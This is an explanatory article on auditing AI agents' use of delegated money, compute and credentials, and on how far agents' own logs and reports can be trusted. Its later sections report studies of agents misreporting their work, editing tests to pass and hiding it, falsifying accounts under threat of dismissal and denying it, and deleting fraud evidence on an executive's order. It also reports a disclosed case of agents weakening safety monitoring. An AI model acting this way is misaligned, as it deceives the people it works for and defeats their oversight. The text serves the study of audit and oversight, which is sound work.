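# Can self-reported records reveal misuse of resources by AI agents?

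## What is delegated, what counts as misuse, and who writes the records

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs, opening files, sending messages or paying for things. Its *principal* is the person or organisation that puts it to work. *Delegated access* is permission for an agent to use its principal's money, computing time, data, accounts or credentials (passwords and digital keys) for a stated purpose. *Misuse* is any use of a delegated resource outside the principal's stated purpose, limits or approvals, whether or not the agent intended it.

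Principals rarely watch the work as it happens. Economists have long studied this as the principal–agent problem, in which one party delegates a task to another and cannot see what the other does. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that delegation to AI agents has the same structure. Afterwards, the principal relies on a record that was usually written by the agent, its software or the company running it.

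Florida's power of attorney statute accepts a similar arrangement between people. It requires anyone acting for another person to keep a record of all receipts, disbursements and transactions made on that person's behalf. So a daughter who manages her father's money under a power of attorney records her own spending. But the bank also keeps a record of the account, and much of the difficulty with AI agents depends on whether a similar independent record exists.

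Suppose a firm wants a model that forecasts electricity demand. It hires a research agent from a second company, the *operator*, which runs the agent and holds its records. The firm rents 64 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) from a cloud provider and lets the agent use them for 30 days, which allows at most 64 × 24 × 30 = 46,080 GPU-hours. It also gives the agent a purchasing card with a 2,000-dollar limit for datasets and software licences. A person at the firm must approve each purchase.

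### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers building on its Claude models, explains how that text can lead to actions. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and the inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, other code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

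That other code is usually the *harness*, the software that runs a model as an agent. In *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the same program both carries out the tool calls that the model requests and records the run.

Suppose the forecasting project needs ten years of hourly weather data, which costs $1,200. The model outputs a request that specifies the purchase tool, the seller and the amount. After someone at the firm approves the purchase, the harness adds the card details and sends the order. The card issuer checks the limit, and the seller takes the payment and releases the files. The harness then adds the seller's reply to the conversation, and the model outputs its next request. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or something else stops the run.

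The model receives no information about the purchase except the text that the harness passed back, so even an honest final report is second-hand. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is draft guidance for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. It would separate the model further from the purchase by barring it from any access to credentials, so that nobody can trick it into disclosing them.

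The request takes effect at the seller and the card issuer, and both can keep their own records. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a working draft that lapsed in November 2026, proposes that the user, the agent and the outside service each record their own part, with a shared identifier linking the entries. The service records the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported about it.

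Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers instead of in the operator's harness. The developer's software receives an account of what ran and what came back, but only Anthropic has first-hand knowledge of those calls.

### What an agent can misuse

An agent uses up computing time, money and tokens (the fragments of text by which model providers measure and bill usage), and the amounts used can be added up. Copying data, such as a customer file, leaves the original in place, so only a record of the access reveals the copying. Credentials matter mostly for what they let an agent access.

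An agent can misuse these resources by exceeding a limit. In the example, it might keep the GPUs running on day 31. This is hard to do when a machine enforces the limit. The payment company Stripe offers cards for AI agents through *Issuing for agents*, which lets a business cap the amount and frequency of spending, restrict the categories of merchant, and approve or decline each transaction as it comes in. Mercury's similar *Agent cards* have daily, weekly or monthly limits, and only a person can create a card.

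An agent can also stay inside every limit but use a permitted resource for a purpose other than the intended one. It might use a week of the firm's GPU time to train a model for one of the operator's other clients. Limits do little to prevent this, because a machine can seldom check what a resource is being used for. Kasselman and colleagues note that an agent's task is normally stated in ordinary language, and their guidance doesn't cover how to translate it into specific permissions.

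An agent can also use access that nobody granted. For example, it might find an administrator's password in a project folder and use it to open the payroll database. The principal delegated the folder and the network connection, but the agent used both in ways the principal had not approved.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law on human agents, says an agent must act only within the scope of its actual authority. This duty covers both broken limits and access without permission. A separate duty forbids using the principal's property or confidential information for the agent's own purposes or a third party's. The Restatement concerns relationships between persons, so it is only a parallel for software. It also lets a principal who knows the material facts consent to conduct that would otherwise be a breach. Such consent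 can likewise permit what would otherwise be misuse by an AI agent, so a record of approvals matters as much as a record of actions.

A legal case can depend on whether someone lacked access to a system or had access and used it for a bad purpose. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had used his patrol-car computer to look up a licence plate for money. His job entitled him to use the database, but not for that purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the main federal anti-hacking statute reaches only people who enter parts of a computer that are completely off limits to them. The sergeant's search would still be misuse in the sense used here, but it would look ordinary in a log, which would show an authorised user making a permitted kind of query.

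### Why intent is a separate question

Auditors of company accounts already separate whether an entry is wrong from why it is wrong. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) classifies a misstatement as fraud if the action behind it was intentional and as error if it was not. Auditors who suspect fraud must follow up, but they do not legally determine whether it occurred.

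The reason is even harder to determine with an AI agent. Suppose the cloud provider's meter shows a week of GPU time on work unrelated to electricity. The readings would be the same whether the model misread its instructions, a fault in the harness sent the wrong job, someone planted instructions in a web page that the agent opened, an employee of the operator typed them in, or the model was pursuing some aim of its own.

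In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) discuss a constructed case in which a user clicks to confirm an email, and conclude that even complete records would not show what the user understood or intended. Records can still establish misuse, because they can show whether a use fell outside its terms, and the definition of misuse does not include intent. Blame, punishment and repair may well depend on intent, which requires other evidence.

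### Seven records and their writers

A run like the firm's can leave seven records. A *self-reported record* is one that the audited party, the party whose conduct is in question, writes or controls. An *independent record* covers the same events, but the audited party can neither write nor change it. Whether a record counts as self-reported therefore depends on who is being audited.

| Record | Who writes it | Self-reported if the agent is the suspect? | Self-reported if the operator is the suspect? |
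|---|---|---|---|
| Final report | The model | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning and transcript | The model writes the reasoning and requests; the harness adds results and saves the file | Yes, except for results the agent cannot alter | Yes |
| Harness log | The harness | Only if the agent can alter the log, or the harness is itself in question | Yes |
| Operator's accounts | The operator's staff or billing software | No, unless they draw on the agent's own report | Yes |
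| Grants | The authorisation server | No | Only if the operator controls the server |
| Cloud provider's meter | The cloud provider | No | No |
| Counterparty's log | The seller or other outside service | No | No |

Most people mean the harness log when they say "the logs". OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has standard fields for each tool's name and the number of input and output tokens. If the agent can run commands on the machine that stores this log, it may be able to edit the log, in which case the log is no more independent than the agent's final report.

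A *grant* is a recorded permission for a specific action or set of actions, issued by an authorisation server. The server is a program that checks who is asking, applies the principal's rules, sometimes asks a person to approve, and returns a token for the agent to present to the outside service. A grant differs from a click on the "Are you sure?" box that many agents display, because the software under examination records that click itself. Kasselman and colleagues insist that a click in the agent's own interface does not amount to authorisation until the server has tied it to a grant.

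The answers that make the last two rows look safest assume that the examiner gets the record directly from its writer. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US audit regulator (the PCAOB), ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly. A cloud bill that the operator downloads and forwards is indirect evidence. Kuehlewind and Birkholz admit two further gaps in their scheme: an outside service may refuse to record what happened, and an operator may collude across all the roles.

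The case is harder when the operator is under suspicion, because four of the seven records, and often the grants too, then count as self-reports. The IAASB similarly notes that auditors of companies are more likely to miss fraud by managers than by employees, since managers can often manipulate the accounting records or override the controls. Zhao and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that self-reported records alone can never clear an agent of misuse.

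If the 30 days go well, the records might look like this:

| Record | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Final report | A statement that the forecasting model is finished, that the agent bought one dataset and one licence for 1,550 dollars, and that it used no other accounts |
| Reasoning and transcript | The model's stated reason for each job and purchase, with each request and result |
| Harness log | 212 training jobs under the project's name, totalling 44,000 GPU-hours; two purchases, of 1,200 and 350 dollars; token counts for each call to the model |
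| Operator's accounts | 44,000 GPU-hours and 1,550 dollars of card spending, both against the forecasting project |
| Grants | One for 64 GPUs, expiring after day 30; one for each purchase, with the seller, the amount and the time a person approved it |
| Cloud provider's meter | 46,080 GPU-hours of rental, with the chips busy for 44,000 and idle for 2,080 |
| Counterparties' logs | One order for 1,200 dollars and one for 350, each with a time of payment |

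The quantities agree across records from different writers, which is reassuring. The purpose is less well supported, because only the records from the agent, the harness and the operator describe the 44,000 hours as forecasting work. The meter counts hours regardless of their purpose.

### Integrity, completeness and occurrence

A record can fail in several ways, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

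*Integrity* means that a record has not changed since it was written. On day 12 the harness logs the weather data at 1,200 dollars. If somebody changes the figure to 200 on day 20, the log loses its integrity.

*Completeness* means that the record includes every relevant event. If the agent starts a 213th job through a command line that the harness does not monitor, the log lists only 212. The log is then incomplete, although its integrity is intact because nobody has tampered with it.

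*Occurrence* means that every event in the record happened. If the log contains a training job on day 9 that no machine ran, it fails on occurrence, though here too its integrity may be perfect. The PCAOB's standard lists occurrence and completeness as separate assertions that a company makes about its accounts.

Dai and colleagues sort faulty records by what went wrong with an entry: omission, rewrite or fabrication. Omitting an entry from the start damages completeness, and fabricating one damages occurrence. The effect of a rewrite depends on when it happens. Changing a logged purchase from 1,200 to 200 a week later breaks integrity. If the harness writes 200 in the first place, an integrity test cannot detect the error, but the log lacks a purchase that took place and contains one that did not.

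The suspected misuse also determines which property of the records to examine first. If an agent made an unapproved purchase and left it out of the log, the record is incomplete, and searching the existing entries will not reveal the purchase. An operator that charges the firm for 5,000 GPU-hours of work that was never done has to add false entries, so the examiner starts with the log and checks whether each job ran.

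## Which claims a record can settle

Suppose the operator assures the firm that "the agent did not misuse its access". Nobody could check that claim as worded, because it covers the GPUs, the card, the data and every password the agent could reach, and does not specify dates or whose rules define misuse.

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent *auditable* when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. For the firm's purchasing card, an auditable claim might look like this:

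| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Purchasing policy, version 2: before each purchase, a signed-in person at the firm approves a grant that names the seller and the amount |
| Actions and period | Every charge the agent made to the firm's card from day 1 to day 30 |
| Records and writers | List of charges (card issuer, sent directly to the auditor); grant log (the firm's authorisation server); harness log (operator) |
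| Decision rule | Contradicted if the agent made a charge that has no match in a complete grant log; supported if the issuer's list is complete and every charge on it has a matching grant; otherwise undecidable |

The new claim is much narrower than the old one. GPU time, data and credentials each need their own claim, with different records. Even for spending, this claim covers only the card. If the agent found the login for a supplier account in a project folder and ordered through that account, the card issuer would have no record of the order. Narrowing the claim makes it checkable, but a reader who sees "supported" may forget what the claim leaves out. One remedy is to list the omissions. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes evidence records for changes to public registries that list which claims each record supports and which it does not.

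Zhao and colleagues borrowed this structure from accountants, who are often hired to check statements other than company accounts. The standard for that work is the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (ISAE 3000). Before taking a job, the practitioner must establish that the criteria are suitable and expect to obtain the necessary evidence. If either condition is not met and the client cannot fix the problem, the practitioner must normally refuse the job. The practitioner may change the terms later only with a reasonable justification, and even then may not disregard evidence found before the change. For an AI agent, a similar rule would stop an operator from changing the period under review after an awkward purchase is found.

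### Three verdicts

Under Zhao and colleagues' decision rule, a claim is *contradicted* when the records establish that an action within its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every action within its scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the framework the later paper builds on, proves that if a log format omits one field that a policy depends on, nobody can judge compliance with that policy from the log, however many events it contains. For example, if the harness records the time and seller of each purchase but not the amount, even ten thousand entries won't show whether the agent kept to the approved amounts.

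When a log can't settle whether a policy was followed, an auditor can still learn what to check next. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) developed an algorithm that treats each fact as true, false or unknown. It checks as much of a policy as the log allows, then outputs the rest to be checked when more information arrives. They applied it to the 84 clauses of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, that cover sending information. They estimated that a computer could settle every basic condition in 17 clauses and at least 80 per cent of the conditions in another 24.

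Many of the remaining conditions required human judgement. A program can check whether a patient consented to a disclosure, for example, but in Garg and colleagues' scheme a person must decide whether a stated purpose counts as treatment. The claim that "the agent used the GPUs only for forecasting" also requires judgement. The firm could ask a person to inspect the training jobs, or it could substitute a rule that a machine can check, such as a ban on jobs that read data from outside the project. However, an agent could obey that rule and still do unrelated work.

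### Why a clean log cannot support a claim

Zhao and colleagues' main result is a proof that no sound method can return "supported" from records alone if the records would look the same had the agent broken the policy and left the violation out.

The proof uses two terms. A *world* is one possible history of the period, including both what happened and what everyone wrote down. A rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. The proof then runs as follows:

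1. In one world, the agent makes two purchases, both with valid grants, and logs them. The claim that every purchase had a grant is true.
2. In another world, the agent makes the same two purchases and a third without a grant, which it leaves out of the log. The claim is false.
3. The log is identical in both worlds, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict in both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the world with the third purchase, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world without it. A sound rule can therefore only return "undecidable".

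The same reasoning works for a log of any length. Suppose a rule returns "supported" for some log. If the claim is false, that result is already wrong. If the claim is true, one more unapproved, unlogged purchase would make it false without changing the log, so the rule would still return "supported", which would now be wrong.

Even a more skilled auditor could not detect the violation from the log alone, because the log would be the same whether or not the violation occurred. But the proof assumes that a violation can occur without changing the records the rule uses. It therefore doesn't apply if the auditor also has the card issuer's own list of charges, because a third purchase on the card would add a line to that list.

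Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. One purchase that the agent definitely made and that has no match in a complete grant log is enough, however many compliant purchases are also recorded. The evidence can come from the audited party, since an operator whose harness log contains an unapproved purchase has in effect admitted to it.

Some violations can be proved without a grant log. If the cloud provider's meter shows the agent's jobs still running on day 31, that reading is sufficient evidence. A missing approval, however, is evidence of a violation only if the record that should contain it is complete. An auditor who has only the operator's files may therefore find conclusive evidence of a violation, but if they find none, they can't determine whether one occurred.

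### The email case

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an email case, using records they constructed for teaching rather than by running an agent. A firm's document agent can read and summarise the files in one folder and email documents. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email".

The auditable version covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under the firm's policy, each one must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. The auditor can use the agent's log, the authorisation server's grant log and the delivery log of the mail gateway, through which all external email must pass. The case presents five states of the evidence, labelled A to E.

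In **State A**, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows the agent to email any address and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could have done in March but not what it sent, so the auditor cannot settle the claim.

**State B.** The auditor has all three records for one email. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway logged delivery of the same file to the same recipient, so this email complied with the policy. The claim about March is still unsettled because the auditor hasn't yet matched the other deliveries.

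**State C.** Another email went to a press address. The agent's log shows a click on a confirmation button in the chat window, and the gateway recorded the delivery. The grant log is complete for the relevant period and has no grant for this email. This single email contradicts the claim for the whole of March. The user may well have wanted to send it, but the policy required an approved grant.

**State D.** The agent's log entry for a third email mentions no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The server's log for that hour was lost during a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so the verdict is undecidable. The auditor reports the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure. A principal who wants missing records to count against an operator could require record-keeping in the policy. The lost log would then be a breach, but it still wouldn't show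 that the email was sent without approval.

In **State E**, the agent's log has valid signatures and passes every integrity check. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the harness doesn't log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

Auditors would recognise the difficulty in State E. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, lists the assertions that auditors test under the standard ISA 315. One of these, occurrence, requires both that a recorded event happened and that it pertains to the organisation under audit. The fourth email went out, but nobody has established that the agent sent it. The verdict on it stays undecidable until another record identifies the sender, such as a gateway entry naming the program that submitted the message.

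### Three conditions for support

Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions that the evidence must meet to support a claim like this. The conditions concern coverage, approval, and the difference between an unaltered log and a complete one.

A self-reported record can't show that no violation occurred unless something rules out unrecorded violations. This is usually done with an independent record of every relevant action, such as the gateway's log for email or the issuer's list for card payments. Agents often have no such record, because by default nothing outside the harness records each action.

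A designer can also try to build software that guarantees a complete log. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes a log as complete "by construction" if no action can take effect before its entry exists. An instruction telling the agent to log its own actions doesn't meet this standard, because a bug or a compromised operator could cause an action to go unlogged. The auditor then needs evidence from outside the log that the software works this way and that the agent cannot bypass it.

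Evidence of approval must show that **a person approved the details that determine the action's effect**, such as the seller and amount of a purchase. A logged click doesn't show this, even if it is genuine, because the audited party could have written the same record if nobody had clicked.

Kasselman and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement in their draft guidance. The authorisation server contacts the person directly, for example through a notification in an authenticator app, so the approval does not pass through the agent. They also describe tokens tied to a single transaction, which stop working if someone changes the amount. They concede that approvals that come up in the middle of a task need more design work.

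The draft's minimum list of audit fields includes the agent, the tool, the action requested and the time. Zhao and colleagues point out that the list in a later version omits details such as the recipient of a message. Nian and colleagues' result implies that no one could tell from a log with only the minimum fields whether an agent had followed a policy on approved recipients or amounts.

Zhao and colleagues prefer that a person grant permission for a defined batch, such as several named documents for one recipient. An auditor can still check each email against that grant. Some people would go further and have a person approve every action, but Zhao and colleagues say this may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes.

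Completeness has to be checked separately from integrity, because signatures and hash chains test only integrity. The logs in both worlds of the proof would pass verification. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. An operator that advertises tamper-proof logs has therefore not yet shown that they are complete.

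Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee support. The mail gateway, for instance, is good evidence of coverage only if the agent has no other way to send email.

### When the assumptions fail

The proofs assume that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their records but never invent any, and that independent writers are accurate. For a contradiction based on a missing approval, they also assume that the grant log is complete. Real cases will often break one of these assumptions.

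The finding that self-reported records cannot support a claim still holds however these assumptions fail. Allowing more kinds of error or dishonesty adds possible worlds, but an auditor still cannot tell apart two worlds that already had identical records. The definite findings, that an email complied or that a claim is contradicted or supported, do depend on the assumptions.

**If the audited party can invent entries**, its own log no longer counts as an admission. In State C, the gateway proved that the email went to the press address, but the evidence that the agent sent it came from the agent's log. In State E, the account turns out to be shared. If someone could have added the log entry later to blame the agent for a colleague's email, the verdict returns to undecidable until an independent record identifies the sender.

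If an independent writer makes mistakes, its record can miss misuse or contradict a true claim. Records can be lost without any dishonesty. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured what happened when several processes wrote to an audit ledger at once. With two writers, 9.66 per cent of the records vanished without warning, and with eight, 31.32 per cent did. If a mail gateway lost delivery records at similar rates, a perfect match between its log and the grants would be weak evidence that every email was approved, because an unapproved one could be among the missing records. A gateway that attributed a delivery to the wrong account could make a true claim look false.

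Zhao and colleagues also assume that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner. An agent that can operate a person's browser might approve its own requests, and the server would log those approvals as valid. Kasselman and colleagues recommend phishing-resistant sign-in methods, such as passkeys, but approval on a separate device that the agent cannot reach would protect better against this failure.

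**If the grant log is incomplete**, State C becomes State D, because the missing grant may have existed and an innocent email would look like a violation. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do, numbers the entries on each channel in sequence so that an omission leaves a visible gap, but this protects only the channels that the system monitors. Designers could apply completeness by construction to the authorisation server. If the server had to write each grant before releasing the token, and the gateway refused any email without a token, every approved email would have a recorded grant unless somebody later lost or deleted the entry. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage cannot distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a run but leave the problem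 open.

Whether a record can settle a claim also depends on who counts as the audited party. In the email case, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department the delivery log. If a client suspects the firm itself, these logs can no longer support the March claim, even if every delivery has a matching grant.

### Reasonable assurance and the value of a clean log

An accountant might object that this standard of proof is too high. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, published by IFAC, the global federation of accountancy bodies, calls for reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level. Under the standard, most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, and auditors cannot be certain they have complete information, even after testing for it. They may also treat documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them. A sound rule in Zhao and colleagues'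 sense must never be wrong in any possible world, and few ordinary audits could meet that requirement. Zhao and colleagues say that their verdicts are not assurance opinions, and they set aside sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter).

The objection is correct that evidence can be useful without being proof. The more likely a log is to reveal misuse, the stronger a clean log is as evidence that none occurred.

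Suppose that 1 per cent of runs like the firm's involve misuse, or 100 in 10,000, and that the other 9,900 always leave clean logs. If logs reveal misuse in 90 per cent of the bad runs, the remaining 10 bad runs also leave clean logs. Then 10 of the 9,910 clean logs come from runs with misuse, so a clean log lowers the probability of misuse from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

If a log would reveal misuse only 10 per cent of the time, 90 of the bad runs leave clean logs. Misuse then lies behind 90 of 9,990 clean logs, or 0.9 per cent, and the auditor has learned almost nothing. In general, if *p* is the probability of misuse before reading the log and *d* is the probability that the log would reveal it, then

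probability of misuse after a clean log = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

When *d* is zero, the probability stays at *p*. Zhao and colleagues' proof applies whenever *d* is below 100 per cent, because some misuse could then leave a clean log. The formula also gives how far the auditor remains from certainty.

An auditor cannot determine *d* from the log itself. A clean log would look the same whether *d* were 90 per cent or 10 per cent, because the two cases differ only in events that were never recorded. More clean logs from the same harness don't settle the question, since one would expect them if misuse were rare, but also if it were common and the harness seldom recorded it.

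The value of *d* also varies with the kind of misuse. Suppose that 80 of the 100 bad runs are accidents, which the log reveals 90 per cent of the time, and 20 are deliberate and leave no trace. Then 8 accidents and all 20 deliberate cases remain hidden. The overall probability of misuse after a clean log is still low, at about 0.3 per cent, but 71 per cent of the hidden cases are deliberate.

An estimate of *d* has to come from outside the log. One method is to plant known violations and count how many the log records. Zhao and colleagues propose a similar trial of their own method, with planted violations and deleted records, but have not run it. Such a trial would measure accidental gaps better than deliberate concealment, since someone hiding misuse can choose what to omit. An independent record of the same events is more useful for detecting concealment, because it can reveal omissions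 that nobody thought to plant.

Under auditing standards, the limits of an audit do not justify relying on weak evidence. ISA 200 requires more persuasive evidence where the auditor sees a greater risk, and auditors may not accept less because better evidence would be difficult or expensive to get. The IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) makes the same point about fraud. ISA 200 requires auditors to disclaim an opinion or withdraw if they cannot obtain reasonable assurance and a qualified opinion would not be enough, which is close to a verdict of "undecidable".

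Accountants can also give a weaker conclusion, called limited assurance. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of ISAE 3000, describes it as a statement of whether anything has come to the practitioner's attention that suggests a material misstatement. Even limited assurance must raise the reader's confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Reading only the operator's log and finding nothing wrong would probably not meet that standard if it lowered the probability of misuse from 1 per cent to just 0.9.

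## How far to trust an agent's own account of its work

An agent's final report is usually the first record a principal reads, and sometimes the only one. In the forecasting example, the firm could also question the agent afterwards or ask it to prepare the project's financial statements.

A false statement in any of these may be a simple *error*, as when an agent miscounts its files or repeats a seller's wrong price. It may also be *overclaiming*, which *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines as reporting an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. An overclaim can be careless or deliberate. *Deliberate concealment* means the agent recognised a fact and hid it. Showing concealment requires further evidence, such as the agent's reasoning about whether anyone will notice,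 an attempt to destroy records, or accurate reports from the same model when it had nothing to hide.

### How often final reports are wrong

Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. They then checked each report against the transcript. They used a generous standard, counting a file as covered if the model had seen a single line unique to it.

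In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. It claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs and did not mention the gap in another 213. So 80 per cent of the incomplete runs, or 55 per cent of all runs, produced a misleading report. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 720 of the 1,237 defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files (58 per cent, counting each defect once per run). Agents that had opened every file missed 342 of 1,055 (32 per cent). But Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce overclaiming, so these rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. The method does not count incomplete work as overclaiming if the agent admits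 to it, but it cannot show whether a false claim was careless or deliberate.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined work reports from ordinary use. They sampled 500 coding sessions that developers had agreed to make public and obtained 435 reports. Of these, 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records established. The figure does not separate errors from overclaims or show whether any were intended to mislead.

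Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after a user objected. Of these, 235 (69 per cent) overstated the success of the work. Smaller numbers of claims misreported an observation, credited work to the wrong place or gave a faulty technical explanation. In one case, an agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10. In another, an agent reported that a fix was running and healthy in production, but the health check it relied on had tested the previous version. Because that check had really been run, a developer looking for supporting evidence would have found some.

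In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. About 3,640 of those episodes, or 22.58 per cent, involved an inaccurate self-report. This percentage is often quoted as a share of problems with coding agents, but it covers only problems that developers visibly objected to. It doesn't show how many sessions or reports were affected, and it excludes false reports that nobody noticed.

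Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of about 48 per cent of the inaccurate reports from the conversation, so their data cannot be used to separate error from concealment either. Agents fixed the problem unprompted in only about 45 of the 1,504 episodes of all kinds that visibly ended in a resolution. The overall rate of problems fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate self-reports became a larger share of the remaining problems.

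User reports also depend on what people notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way its user had not expected, including by misrepresenting what it had done. They do not treat this 2.7 per cent as a failure rate, since people tend to post about unusual or frustrating experiences. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. If those users are right, studies based on complaints undercount severe failures.

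### Evidence of deliberate concealment

Some experiments give agents tasks they cannot honestly complete and check what they report. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with broken tools, missing files or irrelevant documents. When the tool for reading a file was disabled, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5 per cent of tasks and Kimi K2 in 97.5 per cent. Some agents invented a file they had failed to download and saved it under the expected name, so an auditor who asked for the supporting document would have received a fabricated file.

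Guo and colleagues call this deception, but their definition requires only that the report imply more success than the run achieved. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reuses the tasks and describes the same behaviour as a mismatch between report and record, without inferring intent.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, came closer to measuring concealment by comparing models' written reasoning with their statements to the user. They set 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. An agent could pass every test only by breaking the specification or by editing the test file, which the instructions forbade. Seven models each completed 120 episodes, and five cheated, in a total of 467 episodes.

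In 454 of the 467, the model's reasoning recognised the conflict. In 163, it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. This makes simple error an unlikely explanation for most of the misleading reports. What the agents then told the user depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Episodes with cheating | Explained the conflict clearly | Disclosed it at least partly | Recognised it but did not disclose it |
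|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 | 83 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 | 50 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 | 46 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 | 63 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 17 | 98 |
| All five | 467 | 142 | 259 | 159 |

Many of the uninformative reports were literally true. An agent that changes its code to pass a faulty test can truthfully report that all tests pass. Ozer and Nti designed this part of the analysis after reading the transcripts, and they used two language models to classify the reports. GPT-5.6 and Gemini provide only summaries of their reasoning, so the figures for what those two recognised are minimums.

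Other experiments involve money more directly. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models act as a company's financial manager. Each model read five years of accounts, calculated the results and reported them to the board. The instructions included warnings that consecutive losses would lead to the model's dismissal and that its work might not be fully monitored. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three.

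Lu and colleagues ran each model five times. All 40 reports for the profitable years were correct, which shows that the models could do the arithmetic. Of the 60 reports for the loss-making years, 31 contained a false profit. The models also overwrote the original financial data in 23 of the 60 cases. When Lu and colleagues later presented evidence of the changes, every model except GLM-4.5 denied making them.

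The accurate reports in good years, the altered data and the models' written reasoning make error an implausible explanation here. Twenty runs under an explicit threat are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary bookkeeping, but they show why an auditor should not check an agent's financial statement against files the agent can edit. A false profit would match the overwritten data but not the company's bank statement.

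An agent may also conceal things on its operator's behalf. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor staff messages at a fictional trading firm, with instructions to protect its profits and obey its chief executive. The messages indicated that an employee had found evidence of fraud and that the chief executive had then harmed him. The chief executive ordered the agent to delete the employee's messages.

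Agents complied in 105 of 160 runs, and in 85 of those they explicitly reasoned about the fraud or violence first. Four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2, never deleted the messages in a combined 40 runs. The agents that complied were not deceiving the chief executive, and some told him plainly what they had deleted. An agent can therefore be candid with its operator while helping to mislead everyone else, so a record of frank reports to the operator is no reassurance when the operator is under suspicion.

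False denials also happen outside experiments. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be benign over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The case does not establish why the agent made the false denial.

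### When agents report their own faults

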